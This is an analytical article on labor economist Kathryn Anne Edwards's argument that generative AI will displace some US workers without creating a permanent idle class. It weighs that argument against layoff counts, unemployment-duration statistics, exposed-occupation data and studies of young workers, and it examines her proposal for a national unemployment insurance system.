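# Kathryn Anne Edwards on whether generative AI will displace workers

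## Who Edwards is and what she has said about AI and jobs

Kathryn Anne Edwards is an American labor economist, an independent policy consultant and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. She also co-hosts *Optimist Economy*, a weekly podcast on US economic policy. Since 2025 she has taken part in the public debate over how generative AI will affect employment. She expects some people to lose their jobs to it, but she rejects the forecast, which she attributes to the heads of AI companies, that it will leave a large part of the workforce permanently without work. She wants the US government to prepare for the layoffs now, without waiting for a reliable estimate of how many there will be.

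Edwards studied job loss long before she took up AI. A native Texan, she graduated from the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, taught English in Prague for a year and worked at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research organization, before starting a doctorate in economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A UC Davis profile from her time as a graduate student says her dissertation was about how public and private safety nets interact after someone loses a job. She then joined the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, where the National Academy of Social Insurance listed her as an associate economist in 2019. The Roosevelt Institute lists unemployment insurance, recessions, women's labor supply and Social Security among her research fields, and says she has testified to Congress three times.

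Edwards no longer holds a research post. She told the journalist Casey Newton in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* that her main work is now her column and podcast, and she has taken to calling herself an economics influencer. In October 2025, she announced a deal with Norton for her first book. Her statements on AI come from opinion columns and conversations, in which she interprets other people's figures using what labor economists know about unemployment and offers no estimate of her own.

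### Four terms

Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work. A telephone company that installs automatic switching and lets its switchboard operators go has displaced them. The word covers only the loss, so an operator who starts at another firm the following Monday still counts as displaced.

Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Copywriters have high exposure because they spend much of the day drafting text, which a chatbot can also do, while roofers have low exposure. High exposure doesn't mean the jobs will disappear, since a tool that speeds up a task may make the worker more useful. The International Monetary Fund estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed but that AI might harm only about half of those, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Who's Afraid of an AI Jobs-Apocalypse?*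 (2024).

An unemployment spell runs from the day a person starts looking for work to the day they find a job or stop looking. US statisticians call a spell of 27 weeks or more long-term unemployment. Edwards uses the term more loosely, for people who aren't getting hired with their current résumé and will have to change either the jobs they look for or their skills.

Labor demand is the number and kind of workers employers want at a given wage. If software lets two bookkeepers do the work of ten, a firm will want fewer bookkeepers if its workload stays the same, but it may want more if lower prices bring in enough new clients.

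### What she has said, and when

Edwards seems to have said nothing about AI and jobs for more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No known column or post of hers from 2022 to 2024 discusses the subject. In 2024 she was writing about women who earn money by promoting products online, in *The influencer economy exposes a 70-year problem for women*. She and Robin Rauzi, an editor, launched *Optimist Economy* in March 2025, and her earliest traceable discussion of AI and employment is in its 22 April episode.

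For the rest of 2025, AI was one of many topics Edwards discussed. On 13 June she was the guest on the business podcast Prof G Markets. The episode, *Warning Signs From the Labor Market* (2025), covered whether AI poses a real threat to jobs, along with the latest jobs report, tariffs, the Republican tax bill and the minimum wage. She returned to the show that autumn. The list of topics she posted afterwards on her Bluesky account did not include AI. It consisted of the collection of labor statistics, the prospects of boys and men, immigration spending, "trad wives" and labor law. Around the turn of the year she described the AI bubble, the worry that investors have overpaid for AI companies, as "well trod territory" and wrote her column about health care instead.

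That changed on 24 March 2026, when she and Rauzi released an episode titled "If AI Gets Hired, America Can Handle It". It began with occupations that technology has slowly eliminated, including typists, secretaries and switchboard operators. Edwards then argued for rebuilding unemployment insurance so that it distinguishes people who need time to look for a job from people who need a new career, according to the *Optimist Economy* show notes.

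Edwards followed with a sequence of three Bloomberg columns in May. In the first, she proposed replacing state-run unemployment insurance with a national system. In the second, *Is AI coming for your job?*, which the Miami Herald carried on 17 May, she proposed adding a program for people who search for months without finding work.

The last of the three, *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, deals with a problem that neither program would solve. A person who loses a well-paid office job may find another job quickly and still be much worse off. Edwards wrote that the top tenth of US workers earn about $250,000 a year on average and the other nine tenths about $45,000, a ratio of almost 6 to 1, up from 3 to 1 in 1950. Lower-paid jobs are also less likely to come with health insurance, a pension or sick leave, and the income from them is less steady. Among households with incomes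 under $25,000 a year, 42% told the Federal Reserve that their income varies from month to month. So people can be right to dread displacement even if they are sure to work again. Edwards proposed improving conditions for lower-paid workers through higher wages, universal sick days, easier unionization, paid family leave and free childcare.

The Platformer interview, the fullest statement of her view, came out at the start of June, and The Daily Scrape (2026), a newsletter on AI and the workforce, had cited her argument by June 4. By late July she had gone through the three columns again with the hosts of another podcast, Pitchfork Economics, in *AI Job Loss Is Real. The Catastrophe Is Optional*. In August she returned to Prof G for *Here's What The Jobs Report Isn't Telling You*, to discuss the July jobs figures, AI's effect on the labor market and what to do for people who lose work to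 it.

It is hard to establish whether Edwards changed her mind between 2025 and 2026, because the published summaries of her 2025 appearances list AI as a topic but don't give her view. The substance of her view did not change from March to July 2026. AI clearly became more prominent, going from one question in a conversation about the jobs report to the subject of a whole episode and a series of columns.

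Edwards's remedy predates the problem she now applies it to. She studied the safety net for the unemployed as a doctoral student, and in 2025 she was already promoting a podcast episode on how hard it is to claim unemployment benefits. Bloomberg's headline for the first May column was "AI Can Lead to a Fix of This Broken Government Program". None of this counts against the reform, but it means she wanted it independently of any forecast about AI.

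### Her position in four claims

Edwards told Platformer that she "genuinely" believes AI is already both destroying and creating jobs, but she attached no figure to either. Some people, in her view, will get a new job because of AI, some will see their job change and some will lose it. In her columns she goes further and takes displacement as given. In the last of the May columns, she described AI as "poised to destroy good jobs". On Pitchfork Economics she said of the coming losses that "it could be subtle and it could be catastrophic". She does not claim to know that displacement will be small.

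**AI's net effect on jobs may never be known.** When Newton asked Edwards whether AI was creating jobs faster than it was removing them, she replied that this would be hard to know, "ever". One difficulty is that even a single layoff can have several causes. A company may be cutting staff because it hopes AI will let it run leaner, because it hired too many people during the pandemic and because the economy looks uncertain. Its managers may not know which reason mattered most, and they have an incentive to cite AI in the press release because investors like to hear it. Estimating the effect across the whole economy is harder still. Edwards said that few reliable estimates exist even for computers, and that any such estimate would take up a paragraph and its caveats ten pages.

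If no one can measure the balance of jobs lost and gained, neither Edwards nor the people she criticizes can use it as evidence. To her credit, she mostly avoids arguing that the balance is favorable.

**Edwards thinks a permanent idle class is very unlikely.** She attributes the phrase "idle class" to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other AI executives, who she says use it for people AI would put permanently out of work. She accepts the usual first step in their argument, that firms will run with two workers where they had 10, or with 20 where they had 200. But she disputes that tens of millions of people would therefore never work again. She called that conclusion "borderline absurd", though she could see how it might happen and said a lot would have to go wrong first.

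She also made a much milder claim in her Miami Herald column, that not all AI job loss will produce a permanently unemployable worker. Hardly anyone would deny that, so the stronger version from the interview is the one worth testing.

It rests on two factual claims. One is about how fast people find work, and she has stated it in three ways: most spells of unemployment last under ten weeks, half of the unemployed find a job within three months, and the average spell is shorter than three months. A few very long spells raise the average a good deal but barely change the median, so the last figure could be wrong even if the other two are right. She acknowledges that a small share of people stay unemployed for a long time whatever they try, and that this share has grown in the past.

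Edwards's other factual claim, which she made to Platformer, is that the jobs exposed to AI employ too few people for the worst case to happen, because the United States has 170 million workers and they do not all work in AI and tech. That holds if the exposed jobs are roughly those in the technology industry. On a measure as broad as the International Monetary Fund's, more than half of all jobs are exposed, and her argument is much weaker.

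**Government should act without knowing exactly how many jobs will be lost.** Edwards said on Pitchfork Economics that before acting, a policymaker needs "to know that job loss is coming." She had asked Newton whether anyone would behave differently on learning that the figure was 7.5 million rather than 7 million. The estimates she has seen for AI run from five to 15 million lost jobs. About seven and a half million Americans are already unemployed, and she asks why only the AI losses count as a crisis. She attributes the difference to class. Someone who worked in AI once told her that this technology differs from earlier ones because it will replace human intelligence, and she took that to mean that factory workers had never used their intelligence.

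Edwards's case for acting early assumes only that AI will displace some workers and that the present system serves the unemployed badly. Job counseling, retraining and help with moving to another city are useful only if people can find jobs afterward, so most of her program also depends on her being right about the idle class. The exception is public employment, which she would offer as an option to people who cannot find other work.

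## How fast jobs could go: past technologies and the layoffs of 2020

Speed matters to Edwards's case because American employers lay off many people even in ordinary times, about 1.7 million a month in 2024. If AI removed 15 million jobs over ten years, the top of the range of estimates she has seen, it would add 125,000 layoffs a month, which would be hard to pick out in the national figures. If it removed them in a single year, it would add 1.25 million a month, which would be obvious. Edwards thinks the slow version is much more likely. She also thinks the country could cope with the fast one, because it lost more jobs than that in the spring of 2020 and recovered.

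### From invention to layoffs

In Edwards's account, a technology affects workers in stages. It can be invented quickly, but firms adopt it slowly because managers and staff take a long time to get comfortable with it. Once they have, productivity rises, meaning each worker gets more done in an hour. The employer reconsiders how many people to employ, and what kind, only after that. She told Pitchfork Economics that the delays show up in almost a century of US productivity data, where "there's no jumps" that anyone could identify as computers, the internet or Microsoft Office.

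Her claim about the data is too strong. Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995. The economist Chad Syverson, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), put growth at 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Nine years of growth at 2.8% leave output per hour about 12% higher than nine years at 1.5%. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two-thirds of the pickup in the late 1990s to making and using information technology, in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000).

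The timing of the episode supports her, though. Computers did speed up productivity growth, but only about fourteen years after IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, and without mass layoffs. Unemployment fell from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.0% in 2000 as productivity accelerated.

Analysts at Goldman Sachs have used the same history to estimate when AI will raise productivity, Fortune (2026) reported. They expect a J-curve, in which productivity stays flat or dips while firms pay for equipment and reorganization, then climbs. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the PC's debut in 1981, the gains would arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034. Goldman attributes the earlier delay mainly to the work of reorganizing firms around computers, but also to expensive components and to applications, such as the internet, that needed a critical mass of users.

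Some of those costs have returned with AI. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School, who studies workplaces before and after they adopt AI, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the best tools are expensive and may not get much cheaper, since six vendors control almost 80% of the market for the underlying models. He found that AI had not taken over many jobs. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, pointed to obstacles outside the firm as well. Regulators, courts, insurers and professional bodies have to adjust, and they do so more slowly than new models come out.

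### Whether AI will spread faster

A worker can start using a chatbot without waiting for anyone to install a machine. Josh Tyrangiel, who interviewed economists and chief executives for The Atlantic, told Geoff Bennett on PBS News Hour that electrifying America took about 40 years, but AI "rolls itself out". Some younger economists told him they agree with their elders about the historical data but think they are wrong about the technology. They think it will be too late to respond by the time job losses appear in the statistics.

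Surveys give this some support. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas about 20% used a PC three years after its launch. But the lead came from use at home, since the two technologies had spread at about the same pace at work.

Bick's tracker has since shown that 41% of American workers use generative AI on the job, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The share of US businesses using AI is lower, at a quarter, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Use is also often light. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it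 daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. So AI has reached many workplaces quickly, but most workers don't yet depend on it.

A rise in national productivity would not show whether AI is displacing workers, either. The Nightly noted that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Their departure raises the national average even if nobody works differently.

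Edwards's sequence also assumes that existing firms are the ones adopting AI and that they cut staff after productivity rises, but neither has to be true. The Carnegie Endowment's review of the debate lists competition from "AI-first businesses" among the worries of those who expect rapid change. A new firm like this has no old routines to reorganize, and it can take customers from an incumbent that has barely adopted AI. Large incumbents may also cut staff early. Chief executives of Fortune 100 companies told Tyrangiel that investors expected a return on their AI spending this year, and that they would make cuts if they had no gains to show. Those layoffs would come before any rise in productivity and would perhaps result from the lack of one.

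This is the weakest point in her argument on speed. The history of computers is good evidence that firms take years to get much out of a new technology, but poorer evidence about when they will start laying people off in anticipation of the gains.

### The layoffs of 2020

Edwards says the US has already lived through job losses as fast as those feared from AI. She told Pitchfork Economics that the economy lost 22.5 million jobs within five weeks at the start of the pandemic, more than any estimate she has seen for AI. Congress responded with unemployment support and cash for families, the labor market recovered within three years, and people now hardly remember the layoffs.

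Her numbers are about right. Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll counts fell by roughly 22 million between February and April 2020, and more than 20 million of those jobs were lost between the mid-March and mid-April surveys. Total employment returned to its February 2020 level by the middle of 2022, within the three years she gives. Employment in hotels, restaurants and entertainment, which lost nearly half their jobs, did not recover until early 2024.

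The trouble is that most of these layoffs were temporary. In April 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 23.1 million unemployed people, and 18.1 million of them were on temporary layoff, meaning that their employer had given them a return date or they expected to be called back within six months. By September only 4.6 million people were on temporary layoff. Monthly totals don't track individuals, so they don't show exactly how many were recalled, but a fall that steep suggests that most of these people went back to work, largely for the same employers. In October 2026, by contrast, people on temporary layoff made up 10.9% of the unemployed, according to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

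A restaurant that closed in March 2020 still needed a cook when it reopened, but a firm that replaces its copywriters with software doesn't plan to call them back. When Casey Newton asked Edwards what had let the economy reabsorb people who lost their jobs in the pandemic, she answered, "Demand increased again", and added that the type of job lost had not been the problem. People had lost their income, and policy replaced it. She told Platformer that the response should be directed at the person rather than the former employer.

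Part of that applies to AI. If benefits let displaced copywriters keep paying for haircuts and car repairs, barbers and mechanics keep their jobs, and the first round of layoffs doesn't cause a second. But benefits don't restore employers' demand for copywriting, so the copywriters still need someone to pay them for different work.

A closer precedent is the smaller group of people who lost their jobs permanently. Their number rose from 1.3 million in February 2020 to 3.8 million that September, then fell to 1.4 million by March 2022. That recovery took about two years, which is encouraging for Edwards. But employers were advertising a record number of vacancies at the time, and some of those people stopped looking for work without finding any.

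Her two arguments are in tension, because if AI removes jobs slowly, as she expects, there may be no emergency to make Congress act. Congress has temporarily expanded unemployment insurance nine times, each time in response to a recession or crisis, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. A permanent program is meant to lengthen benefits in states with high unemployment, but its triggers work so badly that it has done little. Ten years of layoffs scattered across industries might lead to neither a temporary expansion nor longer benefits under the permanent program. That is a good reason to have a permanent system in place beforehand, as Edwards proposes, but it also makes the pandemic a poor guide to what would happen without that system.

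### How long people stay out of work

Edwards bases her confidence that displaced workers will find jobs on her claim that the average unemployment spell lasts under three months. The published figures seem to conflict with that claim. In October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median at 11.9 weeks and the mean at 27.1. Its *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment* gives a median of 9.9 weeks and a mean of 23.0 for 2025. Very long spells raise the means. In October, 27.6% of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more.

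However, these figures measure something slightly different from what she describes. The bureau asks people who are currently unemployed how long they have been looking for work so far, and such a snapshot overrepresents long spells. In a town where one person is out of work all year and twelve others are out of work for a month each, one after another, a survey on any given day finds two unemployed people. One of the two is in a year-long spell, although twelve of the year's thirteen spells last only a month.

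The relevant measure for Edwards's claim is the average length of a completed spell of unemployment. In a steady labor market, that equals the number of unemployed people divided by the number who become unemployed each week. In October, 7.07 million people were unemployed, 2.17 million of them for less than five weeks, so at least 434,000 were becoming unemployed each week. Dividing 7.07 million by 434,000 gives an average of about 16 weeks at most. The true figure is lower, because many people who start looking for work stop within five weeks and are never counted. Her "less than three months", or 13 weeks, could well be right on this measure, though not by much.

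A spell of unemployment can also end because someone gives up looking for work. In October about 1.6 million Americans wanted a job and had looked within the past year but not in the past month, and the bureau doesn't count them as unemployed. So short spells alone don't support Edwards's claim in the Miami Herald that half of the unemployed find a job within three months.

The average also covers people in very different positions. Nearly a third of October's unemployed were returning to the labor force after time away, and 11% were looking for their first job. Only about a quarter, 1.7 million people, had permanently lost a job, as someone laid off because of AI would. How quickly a student finds bar work is a poor guide to how quickly a laid-off accountant will find a job. If AI displaces many accountants at once, they will compete for the same openings, and Equitable Growth expects their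 searches to take longer.

Spells of unemployment have gradually been getting longer. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reported a median of 12.2 weeks for November, a five-year high, but warned against reading it as bad news. Unemployment had fallen over the year almost entirely among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, which left the long-term unemployed as a larger share of a smaller total. Still, the number of long-term unemployed hasn't fallen. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that long-term unemployment makes up a larger share than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. Graduates are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but less so than they were.

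### What a new job can hide

Someone who finds work after nine weeks counts as a success in all these statistics, whatever the new job pays. Economists who have followed displaced workers for years find large losses in earnings. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, reported long-term losses averaging 25% a year among long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms in the 1980s. The losses were substantial even for those who found jobs at similar firms.

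Workers lose more from a layoff when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), estimated that men laid off in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. The pace of AI layoffs would therefore affect how much each laid-off worker loses, as well as how many people are out of work at once.

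Edwards uses switchboard operators as an example of a job that technology slowly eliminated, but a gradual national trend can hide abrupt local changes. AT&T spent decades mechanizing its telephone exchanges, yet the changeover in any one city was sudden. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* describes research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who found that later cohorts of young women went into other occupations. They also found that women already working as operators were less likely to be employed ten years later, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations.

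The surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s, which economists call the China shock, had a similar pattern. David Autor and colleagues found in *Places versus People* (2025) that total employment in the hardest-hit areas had more than recovered by 2019, mainly because people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived took service jobs, many of them badly paid. The recovery therefore didn't necessarily help the people who had lost their jobs. Manufacturing employment kept shrinking, and the share of the population in work stayed low.

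This evidence supports the last of the May columns, in which Edwards called a fall from an elite job to an ordinary one "a steep drop in security" in pay, benefits and predictability, but it doesn't support the forecast of a permanent idle class. Going from her $250,000 average for the top tenth to her $45,000 for everyone else would be a pay cut of more than 80%. Few people would fall that far, since many displaced workers start well below $250,000 and end up above $45,000. The Pennsylvania losses are a better guide to a typical case, and losing a quarter of its income would still be hard on a family with a mortgage.

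### Her unemployment program

The United States has 53 separate state and territorial unemployment programs. Edwards would replace them with a national program that also covers people who aren't on a regular payroll. A payroll tax on both workers and employers would pay for it. She would also stop asking the former employer to confirm that the worker was not at fault. She told Pitchfork Economics that employers have 21 days to reply and tend to use nearly all of them. Employers have a motive to resist claims because their tax rises when former staff collect benefits.

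Benefits would come in three tiers. For the first six to eight weeks, anyone out of work, including people who quit or were fired, would get generous payments with no questions asked. Those still looking would then get a smaller benefit for up to about six months and meet with an employment counselor. After that, they would enter a long-term program that combines cash with training or education. The time limits could be longer in a weak labor market or for older workers who had spent many years with one employer.

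Edwards accepts the usual objection that people who are comfortable on benefits will take longer to find work, since any cash benefit has some such effect. But she argues that benefits also keep people searching who might otherwise give up and go onto disability programs, which cost more. She cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study that found even the extra $600 a week paid during the pandemic did not discourage people from taking jobs. She adds that the pandemic combined the most generous benefits on record with the fastest recovery.

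The recalls weaken that last argument. Someone waiting for a restaurant to reopen isn't deciding how hard to search, so the fast recovery in 2021 is weak evidence of how a displaced office worker would respond. Better evidence comes from California, where researchers found that unemployment benefits did little to reduce work, according to Equitable Growth. They used administrative records from 2000 to 2020, which cover ordinary years as well as recessions. But the finding applies to benefits at existing levels, and Edwards's first tier would pay more and cover people who chose to leave their jobs.

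For now, the more obvious problem is that too few people get benefits. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 federal finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop paying after 12 weeks. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, many recipients ran out of benefits before they found a job, and their households' income and spending then dropped sharply. A simple first tier would address the low take-up, and the long-term program is meant for people whose benefits run out.

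That program is the most ambitious part of the plan and the least worked out. Edwards says in one column that it would start after six months, and on Pitchfork Economics that it would start after nine months to a year. She gives no cost in either of the two columns on unemployment. A counselor would help each person choose a path. Some would get money to move to a city with more jobs, and the government might buy their house and resell it to spare them a loss. Others would get seed money and mentoring for a business, or a fast route into nursing or teaching. She points to the accelerated degrees that colleges created for veterans after the Second World War, which fit four years of study into about two and a half. People who preferred a public job to benefits could take one, perhaps with the Census or in an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service program.

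Critics say these measures wouldn't get people hired, and Edwards replied in the Miami Herald that this is "hardly a reason not to try". That is a weak answer for a program of unknown cost, and she concedes in the same column that training doesn't create jobs. The case for moving assistance is stronger. Autor and colleagues found that people became less likely to leave the areas hit by Chinese imports, so many workers evidently don't move to better labor markets on their own, though money may not be the only thing keeping them at home.

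Edwards thinks the biggest obstacle is health insurance. Americans who lose a job often lose their coverage with it, and to keep the old plan they must pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. They may first have to spend their savings to qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. She would enroll people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits. That would help a displaced worker even if no counselor could find them a job.

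## What employment data show about exposed occupations and young workers

Edwards's doubts about measuring AI's effect on jobs apply most clearly to counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI, which are the figures that get the most attention. She told Platformer that a company may have several reasons for a layoff, and that shareholders reward it for naming AI.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

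In April 2026, Edwards said in Prof G Markets' *Is the Labor Market About to Tip Us Into Recession?* that companies have always blamed layoffs on something outside their control. She said retailers that replaced staff with iPads blamed the minimum wage, and firms that didn't want to raise pay blamed the cost of health insurance under Obamacare. She thinks it is common for employees to use a chatbot on their own initiative, but she had not seen much of the firm-wide adoption that would lead to large layoffs.

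Figures on AI layoffs usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of all announced cuts, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the figures by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023.

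The fifth of announced cuts that companies attribute to AI is a much smaller share of all layoffs. The 2026 figure averages about 13,000 a month, compared with about 1.7 million layoffs in an ordinary month. Even if every company told the truth and carried out its plans in full, AI would account for less than 1% of layoffs.

The count is also erratic. It stood at 112,713 at the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Employers attributed fewer than 9,000 more cuts to AI over the next three months combined, then 20,992 in November alone. A few large announcements can produce a jump like that, and the jobs may not disappear for years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger,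 Gray & Christmas, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That could mean that AI is spreading through the economy, or only that more kinds of employers are giving it as the reason for job cuts.

Total announced job cuts fell 41% from the year before, a figure sometimes cited by people who doubt that AI is displacing anyone. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in the same months of 2025.

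Edwards is right to distrust these counts, though they could be either too high or too low. They include companies that use AI as an excuse, but leave out companies that replace people without announcing it and jobs that employers decide not to fill.

### The 18 exposed occupations

A better method, which Edwards described to Newton, is to look for occupations whose employment has departed from the general trend or from their own past. Newton put two such findings to her. In one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employment fell 0.2% in 18 occupations exposed to AI, while it rose 0.8% in all others.

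The figures come from the bureau's annual survey and cover the year to May 2025. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, gives 0.8% as the growth of all employment, including the 18 occupations. The error makes little difference because the 18 hold about 10 million jobs, roughly 6% of the total.

The choice of occupations matters much more. The bureau named the 18 occupations in November 2024 as examples of jobs that AI could reasonably be expected to affect, and warned that the list was neither exhaustive nor definitive. As Gizmodo pointed out, it expected AI to help employment in some of them. One of the 18, medical secretaries, is growing quickly because health care is growing. Employment in the other 17 fell 1.6%, for the second year in a row.

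The group's employment fell only because of customer service representatives, who lost 130,180 jobs, a fall of 4.8%, while the whole group lost about 20,000. Employment in the other 17 occupations therefore rose by something like 1.5%, faster than in the economy as a whole. The overall figure is weak evidence about exposed jobs in general, but customer service looks like a real case of displacement, because chatbots can do much of the work and the losses are large.

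Edwards called the comparison "illustrative, but not definitive", which seems fair. As an alternative explanation, she suggested that companies that rely on investors' money and aren't yet profitable might be wary of hiring when interest rates could rise. This fits less well, because it describes software start-ups, while the biggest losses on the list were among customer service representatives, general secretaries and wholesale sales representatives, who work in every kind of business.

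### Two findings from the Dallas Fed

Newton also found that employment in the most exposed sectors had fallen about 1% since late 2022, and that workers under 25 were hit hardest because entry-level jobs weren't being created. He combined two articles by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that use different data and define exposure differently.

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis found that employment in the tenth of industries with the highest AI exposure scores had fallen 1% since ChatGPT's release, while total US employment had grown about 2.5%. Average weekly wages in those industries rose 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally. Falling demand for labor would normally hold down wages as well as employment. Davis's explanation is that AI can replace what graduates have learned from books but makes experienced workers' judgment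 more valuable. Another possible explanation is that firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid workers, which raises average pay.

The claim about how young workers' employment fell comes from Atkinson and Yamco's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They used the government's monthly household survey and sorted occupations into thirds by exposure. The employment share of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, while other groups held steady or grew. Fewer people were going straight into these jobs from outside the labor force, as students do when they graduate, but the young workers already in them weren't being laid off more often. Atkinson and Yamco calculated that even if every lost job had left someone unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. They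 cautioned that something else associated with exposure, such as education, might be the cause.

Edwards found this pattern more intuitive than layoffs. She said that if a chatbot makes her staff more productive, she can expand the business without hiring anyone. But she thought other things mattered much more to young people.

### Interest rates and upskilling

Edwards's own explanation starts with the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in the spring of 2022. She says the labor market peaked about three months later, before ChatGPT existed, and that hiring, job openings, resignations and wage growth have declined since. When employers have many applicants, they can ask for higher qualifications, which she calls upskilling. After the 2008 recession, for example, employers began requiring a master's degree or three years' experience for the same jobs. Young people lose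 out because an employer can hire someone better qualified for little more money. She told Newton that a weak labor market could account for "almost everything" young people are going through, with AI as a partial cause in some cases.

Edwards conceded it was odd that young workers were suffering without a recession, since they usually suffer after one has begun. She also remarked that technology companies prefer to lay off older staff and hire young people who know the latest programming language, but that preference, if they have it, can't explain why they have kept their experienced workers and stopped hiring young ones.

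*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is the most detailed test of her explanation. They followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in the records of ADP, a payroll company, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job loss.

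To see whether interest rates could be responsible, the researchers used earlier estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to a change in rates. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. If rates were the cause, the employment gap between the most and least exposed occupations should shrink once occupations with similar sensitivity are compared. The gap barely changed. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth without the adjustment, and 17.8 points with it. In a second sample of firms, the adjustment reduced the relative decline from 19.3 points to 17.4.

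This test is less conclusive than it looks from those numbers. The estimates of sensitivity predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how higher rates affected software companies that relied on investors' money. They also don't distinguish young workers from old, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) acknowledged.

Other comparisons address Edwards's argument more directly. Leaving out technology firms, or all computer occupations, made little difference. The economists also compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that applies to the whole firm, such as borrowing costs. Young workers in exposed jobs still fared worse, though these estimates were imprecise and changed noticeably when the economists revised their data. The gap also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June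 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

Upskilling is harder to rule out, because it predicts that young workers will suffer while older ones don't. But it should happen wherever applicants are plentiful, and in the less exposed jobs, young people's employment grew about as fast as everyone else's. Atkinson and Yamco compared the pattern with past business cycles and think it doesn't look like an ordinary slowdown either. On the St. Louis Fed's blog, William Rodgers and Alice Louise Kassens have offered a version of Edwards's argument that accounts for part of this evidence. They argue that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later, and a general hiring freeze therefore hurts employment at ages 22 to 25 more in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that they found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

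Edwards's best evidence concerns education. When the Stanford economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 9.1, and in the second sample the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. One possible explanation is that upskilling, disrupted schooling in the pandemic or both hurt young graduates in general. Another is that AI is best at the work people learn to do in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data offer few fair comparisons.

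The economists used Anthropic's records of what people ask its chatbot Claude to do to classify occupations by whether users mostly hand over a task or mostly work through it with the chatbot. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, with no similar decline in the others. That difference is difficult to explain without AI, since higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it.

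### Studies that find less

The Stanford gap may be unusually large because of which employers use ADP. In the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differed mainly in education, health and public administration, and a change in how the bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference.

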